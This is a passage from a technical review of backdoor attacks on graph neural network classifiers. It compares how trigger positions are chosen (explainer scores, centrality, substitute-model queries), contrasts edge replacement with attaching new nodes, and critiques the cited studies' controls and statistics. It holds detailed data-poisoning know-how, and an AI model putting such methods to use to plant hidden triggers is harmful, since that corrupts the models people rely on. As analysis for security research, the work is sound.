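Degree ignores what the classifier has learned. An explainer instead scores edges or nodes by how much they contribute to one model's prediction. *GNNExplainer* (2019) defines the important part of a graph $G$ as the subgraph $G_S$ that has the highest mutual information with the prediction $Y$:

$$\max_{G_S}\ \text{MI}(Y, G_S) = H(Y \mid G) - H(Y \mid G_S)$$

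$H$ is the entropy of the model's output, which is high when the model spreads its probability over several labels and low when it puts most of it on one. *A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2021) points out that the first term is constant for a trained model. The best subgraph is therefore the one that gives the lowest output entropy when it replaces the whole graph as input.

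Trying every subgraph is impractical because an average Mutagenicity molecule has 31 edges, which gives about two billion possible subsets of edges. GNNExplainer instead gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the weights together. It multiplies the adjacency matrix, entry by entry, by a mask $\sigma(M)$, where $M$ holds one adjustable number per edge and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts each number into a weight. A second mask can do the same for node features.

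*Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) sets out the general procedure for explainers of this kind. The explainer runs the model on the masked graph and computes a loss

$$\mathcal{L}(M) = \ell\big(f(G_M), y\big) + C(M)$$

where $\ell$ grows as the model's output departs from the label $y$, and $C$ is a constraint on the mask. In GNNExplainer, the constraint favours masks with few edges and weights close to 0 or 1. Gradient descent then lowers the loss step by step, $M \leftarrow M - r\,\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial M$, with learning rate $r$. At the end, the explainer keeps the $k$ edges with the highest weights, and the important nodes are the ones that these edges connect.

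This method's scores describe what a clean model uses for its original prediction, which is not necessarily where a trigger works best. The constraint also pushes most weights towards zero, so many nodes should end up with nearly equal low scores. Choosing the "least important" nodes may therefore be close to choosing at random from everything outside a small important region.

An attacker has to turn edge scores into node scores. Summing the scores of each node's edges would favour nodes with many edges, while averaging them would not. Two attacks that both use "the most important nodes" can therefore pick different nodes.

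### Most important and least important nodes

In a 2021 experiment on explainability-based attacks, Xu and colleagues used GNNExplainer to choose the host nodes. The attacker runs the explainer on a trained clean model, ranks each graph's nodes by importance, and replaces the edges among the $t$ most or $t$ least important nodes with an Erdős–Rényi trigger. The table gives attack success for the 20% trigger, with the drop in clean accuracy (percentage points) in brackets.

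| Dataset and model | Random | Most important | Least important |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mutagenicity, GIN | 98.24% (2.80) | 93.66% (1.66) | 97.69% (2.65) |
| Mutagenicity, GraphSAGE | 79.73% (1.03) | 73.55% (0.58) | 82.24% (0.65) |
| facebook_ct1, GIN | 100% (3.93) | 95.35% (3.32) | 100% (0.52) |
| facebook_ct1, GraphSAGE | 64.23% (2.27) | 67.22% (2.64) | 69.57% (2.85) |

Injecting the trigger at the least important nodes works better than injecting it at the most important ones in all four cases, by about five points on average. Random selection also works better than choosing the most important nodes in three of the four. In the exception, facebook_ct1 with GraphSAGE, the gap is three points, or about five of the roughly 166 non-target test graphs. With GIN, random selection and the least important nodes perform almost equally well, as expected if most nodes outside the important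 region have similar scores.

The explainer runs quickly. Ranking the nodes took 0.65 seconds per graph for GIN on Mutagenicity, on a laptop processor. Poisoning 5% of the training set means ranking about 145 molecules, which takes around a minute and a half. The access requirement is harder to meet, because GNNExplainer needs the trained model's gradients and the attacker also has to rank the nodes of every test graph.

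Xu and colleagues suggest that replacing the most important subgraph makes it harder for the network to tell the classes apart, so it has to devote more of its capacity to the patterns of each class and has less left for recognising the trigger. They recommend the least important positions to an attacker who wants to avoid detection, since these work about as well as random ones.

Their own accuracy figures do not support the capacity explanation very well. If injecting triggers at the most important positions made the classes harder to learn, clean accuracy should fall more than with random positions, but it falls less in three of the four cases. In the 2024 thesis, Xu concedes that the original explanation was only a hypothesis, with no experimental analysis to confirm it.

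Overlap with existing edges might explain the result instead. At random positions, a seven-node trigger adds a net total of about 15 edges to an average Mutagenicity molecule. If the seven most important atoms form one connected piece, they already have at least six edges between them, so the trigger adds a net total of at most 11. This makes the trigger less conspicuous, as on the densest node sets in Twitter, but the effect is much smaller.

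The network might also learn a weaker association between the trigger and the target label at these positions. A poisoned graph that has lost the evidence for its true class is easier to fit to the target label, so training strengthens the network's response to the trigger less than it would if the trigger had to override that evidence. Running a clean model on the triggered graphs would show how much evidence the insertion destroys, but Xu and colleagues report no such test.

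### A later test with node features

*Rethinking the Trigger-injecting Position in Graph Backdoor Attack* (Xu, Abad and Picek, 2023) returned to the question with a more careful analysis, but for node classification instead of graph classification. The model classifies nodes in the Cora and CiteSeer citation networks, where each node is a publication and its features record which words it contains. The trigger is a pattern written into 5% of a node's features, so "position" here means a set of feature columns rather than a place in the graph.

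Triggers again worked better when placed in the least important features. On Cora with a GCN, the attack success rate rose from 90.08% with the most important features to 98.65% with the least important, averaged over ten runs. In the other three combinations of dataset and model, the gain was between one and two percentage points. The size of the effect seems to depend on the set-up. Xu's thesis reports that the two placement rules differed by only 0.11 points on Cora in the 2021 version of the test, which used a different explainer.

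Xu, Abad and Picek then ran GNNExplainer on the backdoored models to see whether the features that carried the trigger had become the most important ones. They calculated a recall score, the share of trigger positions that were among the model's top features. Nodes on which the attack succeeded mostly had high scores, and those on which it failed generally had low ones. The exception was the GCN on Cora with the trigger at the most important features, where nodes on which the attack failed also had high scores.

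They argue that the same features also support the original label, so a high score there does not show that the model has recognised the trigger. As a check, they doubled the number of top features in the comparison. Scores fell by about half for successful cases but stayed high for failed ones, and the model had assigned every failed node to its original class. This is good evidence that a feature trigger injected at an important position competes with the original label's pattern for the same columns.

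Xu, Abad and Picek leave graph classification to future work, so their result does not show where to place a subgraph trigger. That needs a separate test, because overwriting a feature can erase the old value, whereas rewiring a few important nodes leaves their features and other edges in place.

### Central nodes

Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack of Graph Neural Networks Based on Subgraph Trigger*, take the opposite view of importance. They expect the trigger to work best at nodes that pass information to many others, and they find these from the graph alone, with no model. Each node gets a score that combines its degree with its closeness centrality, which is high when the node is few steps away from all others:

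$$\text{DCC}(i) = \lambda\,\text{DC}_{\text{norm}}(i) + (1-\lambda)\,\text{CC}_{\text{norm}}(i)$$

The subscript means that both measures are first rescaled to the same range, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. In a path of five nodes, the three inner nodes all have degree two, but the distances from the middle one to the others add up to six, compared with seven for each of its neighbours. Closeness can therefore distinguish between nodes of equal degree, which is useful in molecules, where such nodes are common.

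The attacker inserts the trigger at the nodes with the highest centrality scores, a rule called MaxDCC. Sheng and colleagues compared this rule with choosing nodes at random and choosing those with the lowest scores (MinDCC), using a four-node trigger and a GIN. The attack success rate was 97.10% with MaxDCC, 94.20% with random selection and 88.41% with MinDCC. These figures match those they give elsewhere for DD, a dataset of protein structures with 284 nodes on average.

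These percentages correspond to successes on 67 of 69 test graphs for the most central nodes, 65 for random nodes and 61 for the least central. The two-graph difference is no evidence that central nodes work better than random ones, and even the most and least central nodes differ by only six graphs.

It is also doubtful that this experiment tested a subgraph. The trigger had the target class's average density, which is between 0.02 and 0.04 on DD. At that density, a trigger with six node pairs has no edges in more than three-quarters of Erdős–Rényi draws. Sheng and colleagues also replace the chosen nodes' features with values drawn to be unlike those of the target class. The network may therefore have learned these unusual features rather than a subgraph, and central nodes would spread them to more neighbours.

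*Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* (2025) makes the reverse choice. For graph classification, the attacker connects the three nodes with the lowest betweenness centrality, which measures how many shortest paths between other nodes pass through a given node. Every node with a single edge has a betweenness of zero, so the rule tends to pick nodes on the periphery of a sparse graph. The experiment compares the whole attack with other attacks on PROTEINS but does not test the same trigger at other nodes, so it does not show whether the rule helps. *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* also selects nodes separately for each graph, but changes their features rather than their edges.

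### Ranking nodes with a substitute model

Zheng and colleagues combine both kinds of importance in Motif-Backdoor, their attack with chosen motifs. They first rank the nodes of a host graph by degree and keep the top $k$ as candidates, which leaves fewer nodes to test with a model.

They then estimate how much each candidate matters to the classifier. Since they assume that the attacker cannot see inside the target model, they build a substitute. The attacker sends the available graphs to the target model, records its confidence scores, and trains a two-layer GCN to reproduce them. For each candidate node $r$, the attacker deletes the node and measures the change in the output of the substitute model $F$:

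$$\text{subscore}_r = \left|F(G \setminus r) - F(G)\right|$$

The attacker places the trigger on the nodes with the largest changes. This requires no gradients from the target model, but the attacker must query a trained version of it, which the attack by Zhang and colleagues does not require. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that so many queries could expose the attack.

This measure differs from GNNExplainer's. Suppose a molecule has two separate groups of atoms, each enough on its own to make the model predict "toxic". Deleting an atom from one group changes little, because the other group still supports the prediction, so this measure gives all these atoms low scores. GNNExplainer might instead keep one whole group and give its edges high weights.

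To measure the benefit of choosing the injection position, Zheng and colleagues inserted the same kind of motif at random nodes and at nodes chosen by their rule. They used triggers of at most four nodes and a 10% poisoning rate, and averaged all results over five runs.

| Dataset | GCN: random / chosen | SAGPool: random / chosen | GIN: random / chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PROTEINS | 71.92% / 88.59% | 67.78% / 71.35% | 70.30% / 89.08% |
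| AIDS | 92.69% / 96.87% | 65.42% / 65.89% | 98.75% / 99.75% |
| NCI1 | 96.12% / 98.26% | 88.01% / 97.63% | 97.71% / 99.72% |
| DBLP_v1 | 31.62% / 64.57% | 70.11% / 71.28% | 70.74% / 72.78% |

The chosen positions do better than random ones in all twelve cases, by about eight points on average. But four cases account for more than 80% of the total gain, and the median gain is only about three points. Some of the gains are small because random positions already reach 96% or more. That doesn't explain the small gain on AIDS with SAGPool, where success remains at about 65%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that SAGPool's pooling step may discard trigger nodes, which would limit any selection rule that favors nodes the step tends to drop.

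The largest gain, 33 points on DBLP_v1 with GCN, is the least convincing because it may reflect an unusually poor starting point. The four-node path did better at random positions (67.46%) than the full attack does here.

Choosing the positions also reduces the average clean accuracy drop from 3.5 to 2.6 points. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to selecting structurally important nodes, which they say limits the damage to the graph, but it is unclear why rewiring important nodes should do less damage than rewiring random ones. A more natural explanation is that the network learns the trigger more easily at these nodes, so the false labels interfere less with its other predictions.

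The number of candidates $k$ has little effect on attack success, which stayed between 97.72% and 98.55% on NCI1 with GCN over the values tested. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that the second stage contributes most to the attack's success. However, random positions already give 96.12% in that setting, so neither stage could have had a large effect. Running each stage alone on PROTEINS, where position matters much more, would be a better test.

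### The disagreement over important nodes

Zheng and colleagues also reran two earlier attacks, one that places the trigger at the most important nodes according to GNNExplainer and one that uses MaxDCC. The table gives each attack's gain in attack success, in percentage points, over an Erdős–Rényi trigger at random nodes.

| Dataset | GCN: most important / most central | SAGPool: most important / most central | GIN: most important / most central |
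| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PROTEINS | +16.8 / +19.0 | −0.6 / +1.9 | −1.8 / +19.8 |
| AIDS | +6.3 / +43.8 | +2.3 / +8.7 | +1.1 / +2.0 |
| NCI1 | +2.7 / +16.4 | +30.8 / +40.9 | +19.9 / +22.8 |
| DBLP_v1 | +1.2 / +18.4 | +15.6 / +1.2 | +2.0 / +20.4 |

Injecting the trigger at the most important nodes worked better than injecting it at random ones in ten of the twelve cases, and the differences in the other two are well within the variation between runs. Xu and colleagues found the reverse in three of their four cases, even though both groups used GNNExplainer for the same purpose and tested GIN on molecules.

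Chance could account for much of it. Xu and colleagues do not report how many runs they made or how much their results varied. In the experiments of Zheng and colleagues, the standard deviation across runs of these two attacks ranges from 0.2 to 5.6 points. If each figure from Xu and colleagues comes from a single run, a loss of four to six points could easily be noise. The gains of 15 to 31 points in the table are harder to attribute to chance.

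A ceiling effect explains why Xu and colleagues saw no gains with GIN, where random positions already reached 98% and 100%. It cannot explain the losses, including the six-point loss with GraphSAGE on Mutagenicity, where random positions reached only 80%.

The experiments differ most obviously in trigger size, but the share of the graph that the trigger covers does not by itself explain the results. Four nodes are about 10% of an average PROTEINS graph, 13% of an NCI1 graph, 25% of an AIDS graph and 38% of a DBLP_v1 graph. Important positions beat random ones in all six cases on AIDS and DBLP_v1 and lost only on PROTEINS, so covering a fifth of the graph does not seem to be enough to make important positions harmful.

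The absolute number of trigger nodes may matter more, at least for molecules, because atoms can form only a few bonds. No atom in Mutagenicity has more than four neighbours, according to statistics from Sheng and colleagues. In a four-node trigger of density 0.8, each node has 2.4 trigger edges on average. If these don't overlap with existing edges, an atom with one neighbour would have about 3.4 after injection, which is within the normal range, but an atom with three would have about 5.4, more than any atom in the clean dataset. A small trigger is therefore much more noticeable at well-connected atoms.

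In a seven-node trigger, like the one Xu and colleagues used on Mutagenicity, each node has 4.8 trigger edges on average, so even an atom that had one neighbour ends up with nearly six. The trigger therefore produces chemically impossible atoms wherever the attacker puts it. A well-connected position offers no advantage, and could be slightly worse because more of the trigger overlaps with existing edges. This explanation would reconcile the two results on molecules, but nobody has tested it. Repeating one experiment on Mutagenicity with triggers of three to eight nodes would test it.

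The same reasoning may explain why MaxDCC does better than GNNExplainer in eleven of the twelve cases. MaxDCC selects high-degree nodes directly, whereas the atoms that matter most to a classifier need not have many neighbours. On AIDS with GCN, the most central positions gain 44 points and the most important ones only six. The measure of importance therefore seems to matter a great deal, but it alone cannot explain why two groups that both used GNNExplainer disagree. They may have converted edge scores to node scores differently, or applied the explainer to different models.

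Trigger shape is a less likely cause, but it could distort individual results in the table. Zheng and colleagues specify a density of 0.8 for the random attack but none for the other two. Even if all three used 0.8, a four-node Erdős–Rényi trigger would have six edges in about a quarter of draws and four or fewer in about a third. On NCI1 with SAGPool, replacing the random trigger with a chosen motif under the same position rule added 33 points. A different draw could therefore produce part of the 31-point gain at important nodes. Using the same list of triggers for every position rule would remove this problem.

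### Where to attach a new subgraph

Position should matter less when the attacker adds the trigger as new nodes, because the host graph keeps all its edges and the readout includes the new nodes wherever they connect. *BadImplant* compares five ways of choosing the host node to which the trigger connects: at random, by highest or lowest degree, and by highest or lowest similarity. When degree is the only node feature, any feature-based similarity also compares only degrees.

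The four fixed rules reached success rates between 97.75% and 99.42% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.46 to 2.96 points. Random selection reached success rates of at least 99.89% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.75 points. *BadImplant* concludes that random selection is best on both measures. It suggests that always attaching triggers to the same type of node interferes with what the network learns about clean graphs.

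The figures for random selection in this comparison appear to come from a different dataset. *BadImplant* describes the test as using Reddit-Multi-12k, but the lowest success rate and the accuracy drop for random selection are identical to its main results for CIFAR-10. Its main results for Reddit-Multi-12k, which also use random selection, show success rates between 98.72% and 99.64% and an accuracy drop of 0.50 points.

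If the four fixed rules were tested on Reddit-Multi-12k, random selection has no advantage in attack success, because its true success rates on that dataset overlap with those of the fixed rules. If the whole test used CIFAR-10 and the text names the wrong dataset, random selection is better by at most about two points.

Random selection lowers clean accuracy by 0.50 or 0.75 points, depending on the reading, and the fixed rules lower it by about two points more in either case. The highest-degree and lowest-degree rules lower accuracy by almost the same amount, which is odd because they attach triggers to opposite kinds of node. The Reddit-Multi-12k test set has about 2,400 graphs, so an accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of about one point. Attackers and defenders should not rely on a two-point effect from moving a single connecting edge until repeated runs confirm it.

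## Replacing edges or attaching new nodes: tests with several triggers

Moving the connecting edge has little effect on an attachment attack, but choosing between attachment and replacement may matter much more. *BadImplant* (Khan, Miah and Bi, 2026), first posted in January as *Multi-Targeted Graph Backdoor Attack*, compares the two methods most directly. Its setting is demanding because one model has to learn three triggers and assign a different label to each.

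Attacks on node classifiers could already target several labels. *Multi-target & Multi-trigger Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2023) switches between target labels by changing the trigger's values, with success rates of up to 99.72%. *Attack by Yourself* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a pool of subgraph triggers to target many categories.

### Results on five datasets

For each of the three Erdős–Rényi triggers in *BadImplant*, the attacker poisons 5% of the training graphs in every class except that trigger's target class. With ten classes, the three triggers together poison about 13.5% of the training set. Khan and colleagues wrote their own version of the replacement attack and ran it on the same GCN, with the same trigger sizes, densities and poisoning rates as the attachment attack.

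The comparison uses CIFAR-10, two sets of Reddit threads, MNIST (graphs made from images of handwritten digits) and ENZYMES (600 protein structures in six classes). The table gives each trigger's success rate and the drop in clean accuracy in percentage points.

| Dataset (clean accuracy) | Replacement: success | Drop | Attachment: success | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (90.60%) | 2.50%, 21.90%, 78.12% | 72.54 | 99.82%, 99.94%, 99.85% | 0.10 |
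| CIFAR-10 (52.56%) | 99.26%, 99.00%, 99.52% | 0.89 | 99.95%, 99.89%, 99.94% | 0.75 |
| ENZYMES (59.17%) | 19.80%, 14.00%, 75.49% | 34.17 | 93.07%, 89.00%, 94.11% | 3.34 |
| Reddit-Multi-12k (49.64%) | 58.49%, 87.00%, 57.14% | 0.92 | 99.64%, 98.76%, 98.72% | 0.50 |
| Reddit-Multi-5k (56.56%) | 64.04%, 82.29%, 37.36% | 0.10 | 98.85%, 99.25%, 96.38% | 0.30 |

Attaching new nodes works on all five datasets. Replacing edges works about as well on CIFAR-10 and succeeds unevenly on Reddit, with almost no loss of accuracy. On MNIST and ENZYMES it fails and also severely reduces the classifier's accuracy, to 18.06% on MNIST.

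*BadImplant* describes inserting each trigger into the entire test set, which would count graphs already in the target class. But the ENZYMES success rates correspond to 101, 100 and 102 graphs rather than the full test set of 120, so the experiment apparently excluded the target class, as is usual.

### The collapse on MNIST and ENZYMES

*BadImplant* gives two reasons why replacement fails: the triggers interfere with each other, and rewiring distorts the host graphs.

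Interference could explain why a model confuses the triggers. A model that cannot tell the three triggers apart at all assigns the target labels in the same proportions whichever trigger is present, so the three success rates add up to about 100% at most. The total is 102.5% on MNIST and 109.3% on ENZYMES, but 298% out of a possible 300% on CIFAR-10.

Neither reason explains the loss of clean accuracy. Clean test graphs contain no triggers, so there is nothing to interfere. Even if the model could not detect the triggers during training, at least about 85% of each digit's graphs would still have the correct label, so that label would remain by far the best guess.

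Distortion is also a poor explanation, because the attack leaves about 86% of the training graphs untouched. Distortion should also do more harm on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by less than a point. By the formula for edge changes, replacement changes a number of edges equal to at least a fifth of the host graph's edge count on CIFAR-10, and at most a tenth on MNIST. These limits allow for the published edge counts possibly including each edge twice.

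The low accuracy also makes the success rates hard to interpret. A model could ignore its input and give every MNIST graph, clean or triggered, one of the three target labels in roughly the proportions in the table. Its clean accuracy would be about 10%, not far below the actual 18%. The same calculation for ENZYMES gives about 15%, compared with an actual 25%. The 78.12% success rate on MNIST may therefore come from a broken classifier that favours one label rather than from a backdoor. Checking this would require knowing how often the model assigns clean graphs to each target label, but *BadImplant* reports only overall accuracy.

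The collapse seems more likely to come from a bug in the code that builds the rewired graphs, such as one that gives their nodes features on the wrong scale. A failed training run is also possible, since the table gives one figure per setting with no spread across runs, but training would have had to fail on two datasets.

### What happens to node features

The two attacks may differ in their node features as well as in how they insert the trigger. With attachment, a trigger's random node features are enough to identify it. *BadImplant* does not specify what happens to node features when edges are replaced. In the original attack by Zhang and colleagues, the rewired nodes keep their own features.

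If the replacement baseline also keeps them, the model has to tell the triggers apart by their edges. In that case, it is hard to believe that a GCN could sort the CIFAR-10 triggers into three classes with 99% accuracy. Each trigger has about 24 nodes and 221 edges, and the edge counts of two randomly drawn triggers typically differ by only about 3%. The attacker also puts the trigger on different nodes in each image.

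If the baseline instead overwrites the features with random values, that would explain the CIFAR-10 result. But replacement should then have worked on MNIST too, because each trigger would have 15 nodes with three random features each and would appear in more than 2,000 training graphs. Neither interpretation explains the results on both datasets, which is another reason to suspect a fault in the code or the data processing.

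Replacement can fail on ENZYMES even with a single trigger, and it does not necessarily ruin the classifier. *A Semantic Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (Dai, Xiong and Cao, 2023) tested Zhang and colleagues' replacement attack with one trigger on a three-layer GCN. The attack succeeded on 92.12% of graphs on AIDS and 99.85% on NCI1, but only 30.91% on PROTEINS and 24.55% on ENZYMES. On ENZYMES, it poisoned about 24 training graphs, close to the 20 per trigger in *BadImplant*, and lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points.

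Dai and colleagues' own attack changes node features but not edges. They choose a type of node that already occurs in the data and relabel some of the training graphs that contain it. To attack a test graph without such nodes, they give a few randomly chosen nodes the features of that type. On AIDS, changing two atoms produced a 99.87% success rate. On ENZYMES, changing 11 nodes produced 87.96%, close to the 89% to 94% that attachment achieves in *BadImplant*.

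Features could therefore account for most of attachment's advantage on ENZYMES. The comparison is loose, because 11 nodes are a third of an average ENZYMES graph and the attack lowered accuracy by 7.37 points. But in the same experiments, GTA also used replacement, optimised both edges and node features for each graph, and reached 99.9% on all four datasets.

A better test would combine each insertion method with each treatment of the features, using one trigger and then three. Nobody seems to have published such a test or independently repeated the comparison in *BadImplant*.

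### Replacement on the Reddit threads

The comparison is fairest on the Reddit datasets, where degree is the only node feature and both methods have to rely on structure. Averaged over the three triggers, replacing edges succeeds on 67.5% of graphs in Reddit-Multi-12k and 61.2% in Reddit-Multi-5k, while attaching new nodes succeeds on 99.0% and 98.2%. Accuracy stays within one percentage point of the clean model's in every case, so a broken classifier cannot explain the gap.

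One possible reason is that replacement makes the trigger less consistent from one graph to the next. A 39-node trigger on Reddit-Multi-12k attaches to the host graph by a single edge. After the first GNN layer, only the trigger node at that edge and its neighbours can differ between graphs, so most of the trigger contributes the same vectors every time. Under replacement, the 39 nodes keep about 80 edges to the rest of the host graph. Their degrees and their neighbours' degrees then vary with the host, which makes it harder to recognise one particular trigger. This explanation follows from how the two methods work, and *BadImplant* does not test it.

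Experiments with a single target label suggest that models do confuse random triggers. On Twitter, Zhang and colleagues' attack worked almost as well when they generated a new random trigger for each graph. *More is Better (Mostly)* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result in federated learning, where each malicious participant used a different Erdős–Rényi trigger but the same target label. In most cases, one participant's trigger worked about as well on the final model as all the triggers combined. Individual triggers also activated the backdoor in models trained with the combined trigger. This confusion helps an attacker who uses one target label, but when there are three, it causes many graphs to be assigned the wrong target label.

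Confusion between labels may not be the only problem on Reddit. *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) also used one target label and inserted four-node triggers at random positions. On Reddit-Multi-5k, the attack succeeded on 57% of graphs when each malicious participant had a different trigger and 40% when all shared one. Accuracy was 0.52 either way, compared with 0.53 without an attack. Replacement was therefore only moderately successful even though the triggers did not compete for labels. However, four nodes are less than 1% of an average graph in this dataset, whereas the triggers in *BadImplant* have about 51 nodes.

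Yang and colleagues' result also shows that using several triggers does not necessarily weaken an attack. Different triggers did better than a shared one on all six of their datasets, by 4 to 18 points. Part of this gain may come from how they matched the two attacks. Both had the same total number of trigger edges, but the shared trigger was denser, so the shared-trigger attack may have had fewer malicious participants.

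The settings in *BadImplant* may also favour attachment on Reddit. Both methods use a trigger density of 0.2, chosen by cross-validation. Khan and colleagues probably tuned this value for attachment, so replacement might do better at another density. Running both methods with a single trigger over a range of densities would show how much of the gap comes from the insertion method.

### The number of connecting edges

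On CIFAR-10, *BadImplant* also varies the number of edges joining an attached trigger to the host from one to five. Success rates stay between 99.86% and 99.98%, and the accuracy drop stays between 0.75 and 1.07 points with no trend. *BadImplant* concludes that a single edge is enough.

The attack might work without an edge linking the new nodes to the host graph, because the readout includes those nodes either way. Testing a trigger with no connecting edge would show whether the model uses the connection.

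Tests with more connecting edges would help to explain the difference between the two insertion methods. When an attacker rewires 24 nodes of a CIFAR-10 graph, those nodes keep roughly 150 to 300 edges to the rest of the graph, depending on how the dataset counts edges. An attached trigger with five connecting edges has far fewer. If replacement is weaker on Reddit because the host graph blurs the trigger, an attached trigger should also become less effective there as the number of connecting edges approaches 80. On CIFAR-10, the random node features would probably hide this effect.

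### The number of target labels

The remaining test increases the number of triggers on CIFAR-10 from three to ten, so each class is the target of one trigger. The table also gives the share of training graphs that the attacker poisons, assuming no graph receives two triggers.

| Target labels | Training graphs poisoned | Average success | Clean accuracy drop (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 13.5% | 99.93% | 0.75 |
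| 4 | 18% | 99.89% | 1.20 |
| 5 | 22.5% | 99.92% | 1.18 |
| 8 | 36% | 99.89% | 2.46 |
| 10 | 45% | 99.87% | 3.13 |

With ten triggers, an attacker can make the model assign almost any graph to any class. Accuracy drops by about three points, which *BadImplant* attributes to the larger number of poisoned graphs.

The poisoning-rate sweep supports this explanation. With three triggers, accuracy fell by 1.39 points when 27% of the training graphs were poisoned in total, and by 2.66 points when 40.5% were. These drops fit between the rows of this table. Accuracy seems to depend on the total share of poisoned graphs, regardless of how many triggers the attacker uses.

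If so, an attacker could add target labels with little downside by poisoning fewer graphs for each one. Ten triggers at a 1% rate would poison only 9% of the training set, and three triggers at that rate succeed more than 99% of the time.

*BadImplant* cites the high success rates as evidence that many triggers can coexist without interference. This result is unsurprising on CIFAR-10, because ten sets of random node features are easy to tell apart. The Reddit datasets, which have no such features, would be a harder test.

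## Control conditions and repeats on other networks and datasets

A clean model might also misclassify some triggered graphs, so a high attack success rate alone does not show that a model has learned a backdoor. To measure the backdoor's contribution, an experimenter also has to test a clean model on triggered graphs and the backdoored model on clean graphs from the non-target classes.

### How much of the success comes from the backdoor

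Zhang and colleagues ran all the combinations at their default settings. The table gives the share of non-target test graphs that received the target label.

| Graphs with the trigger | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40% | 19% | 25% |
| Training graphs only | 45% | 28% | 37% |
| Test graphs only | 51% | 24% | 52% |
| Both | 78% | 82% | 75% |

The last two rows use the same kind of triggered test graphs and differ only in the training data, so poisoning adds 27 percentage points to the success rate on Bitcoin, 58 on Twitter and 23 on COLLAB. The attack success rates on Twitter and COLLAB are only seven points apart, but poisoning adds less than half as much on COLLAB.

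Even these differences somewhat overstate the effect of a learned link between trigger and label, because poisoning also makes the model favour the target label on graphs without a trigger. If the side effects of poisoning and of inserting the trigger simply added up, success would be 56% on Bitcoin, 33% on Twitter and 64% on COLLAB. The actual rates are 22, 49 and 11 points higher. The calculation is crude, since percentages don't have to add up, but it suggests that the learned link explains most of the result on Twitter and little of it on COLLAB.

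Zhang and colleagues attribute the side effects to lower accuracy, which raises the success rate when there are only two classes. COLLAB has three, but its target class is the largest, with 1,589 of the 3,321 training graphs, so an inaccurate model tends to predict it. A model that guessed in proportion to the class sizes would predict it 48% of the time, close to the clean model's 52% on triggered graphs. On Bitcoin, the clean model's 51% is about what random guessing between two classes would give.

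On Twitter, however, lower accuracy only partly explains the second row. Without any trigger, the backdoored model classifies about 69 of the 245 fake accounts as genuine, compared with 47 for the clean model. Overall accuracy falls only from 71% to 69%, or about ten graphs, so the model must have become better at recognising genuine accounts, with roughly 85 errors instead of 97. Poisoning has made the model more likely to label accounts as genuine, and the small drop in accuracy largely hides an increase of almost 50% in the number of fake accounts it misses.

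Zheng and colleagues do not report these controls for their motif attacks, but their clean accuracies can serve as a rough substitute. On DBLP_v1, the clean GCN is 80.24% accurate. If its errors fall evenly on the two classes, it gives the target label to about 20% of non-target graphs. The random-subgraph attack succeeded on 14.29% of graphs, and the version that chooses positions with GNNExplainer on 15.5%. Both rates are below 20%, so neither is evidence that the model learned a backdoor.

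The same check makes some mediocre results look better. On AIDS, the clean GCN classifies 98.64% of graphs correctly, so it can give the target label to at most 1.7% of the non-target graphs. The random trigger's 49.38% success rate is therefore almost entirely due to the trigger, the poisoning or both. Its slightly higher rate on PROTEINS, 51.53%, is less impressive because the clean GCN misclassifies about a quarter of that dataset.

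*BadImplant* doesn't report testing its triggers on a clean model either, but one experiment partly makes up for this. In it, ten triggers lead to ten different labels with an average success rate of 99.87%. Attached nodes with random features might well push a clean model towards some label, but there is no reason to expect the labels to match the attacker's choice for all ten triggers.

### Sampling error and repeated runs

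The Bitcoin success rate of 78% comes from 110 test graphs. For a success rate $p$ measured on $m$ graphs, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

which gives about 8 points for Bitcoin, 5 for Twitter and 3 for COLLAB. The main effect survives this uncertainty. Treating the last two rows of the table as independent samples, poisoning adds 27 points on Bitcoin with a margin of about 12. Smaller differences do not survive it. The rise from 40% to 45% on Bitcoin when only the training graphs contain triggers amounts to five or six transactions.

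This margin covers only the choice of test graphs. Retraining the network with different starting weights or a different random trigger can also change the result. Zhang and colleagues and *BadImplant* report no repeated runs, and Xu and colleagues report none for their explainability experiments.

The best evidence on how much runs vary comes from a defensive use of the same technique. In *Watermarking Graph Neural Networks based on Backdoor Attacks*, Xu, Koffas and colleagues (2021) describe how a model's owner can plant a backdoor and later use it to recognise stolen copies. They trained ten clean and ten watermarked models on the NCI1 molecules with DiffPool, a network that merges nodes into clusters. The watermarked models gave the target label to between 89.52% and 99.78% of the triggered graphs (average 96.01%), compared with between 0.70% and 14.85% for the clean models (average 7.6%).

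Noise could not plausibly produce a gap of 88 points. But two runs of the same watermark can differ by ten points, which is more than most of the differences between trigger positions in the explainability experiments.

Zheng and colleagues averaged five runs and published standard deviations, which makes their large gaps in attack success more credible. Small changes in clean accuracy are much less informative. They present their attack as the least damaging because it lowers accuracy by 2.65 points on average, compared with 2.75 for the attack that places triggers at central nodes. But the standard deviation of the accuracy drop in a single setting is often above two points, so the 0.1-point difference is not evidence that their attack does less damage.

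### Settings with the same name

The same poisoning rate can produce different shares of false labels, depending on which classes the poisoned graphs come from. When Zhang and colleagues poison 5% of a dataset with two equal classes, only 2.5% of the training set gets a false label, because half of the selected graphs already have the target label. The watermarking experiments poison 15% and draw only from the other classes, so every selected graph gets a false label. Their share of false labels is therefore six times as high, although their poisoning rate is only three times as high.

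*BadImplant* applies the rate separately to each trigger and each non-target class, so 5% means 6,075 of the 45,000 CIFAR-10 training graphs. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, 5% would be 2,250.

*BadImplant* also leaves unclear whether those 6,075 poisoned graphs replace their clean originals. Its text combines the poisoned graphs with the "remaining clean data", which implies that they do. But its algorithm adds them to the full clean training set, which makes them 12% of the total.

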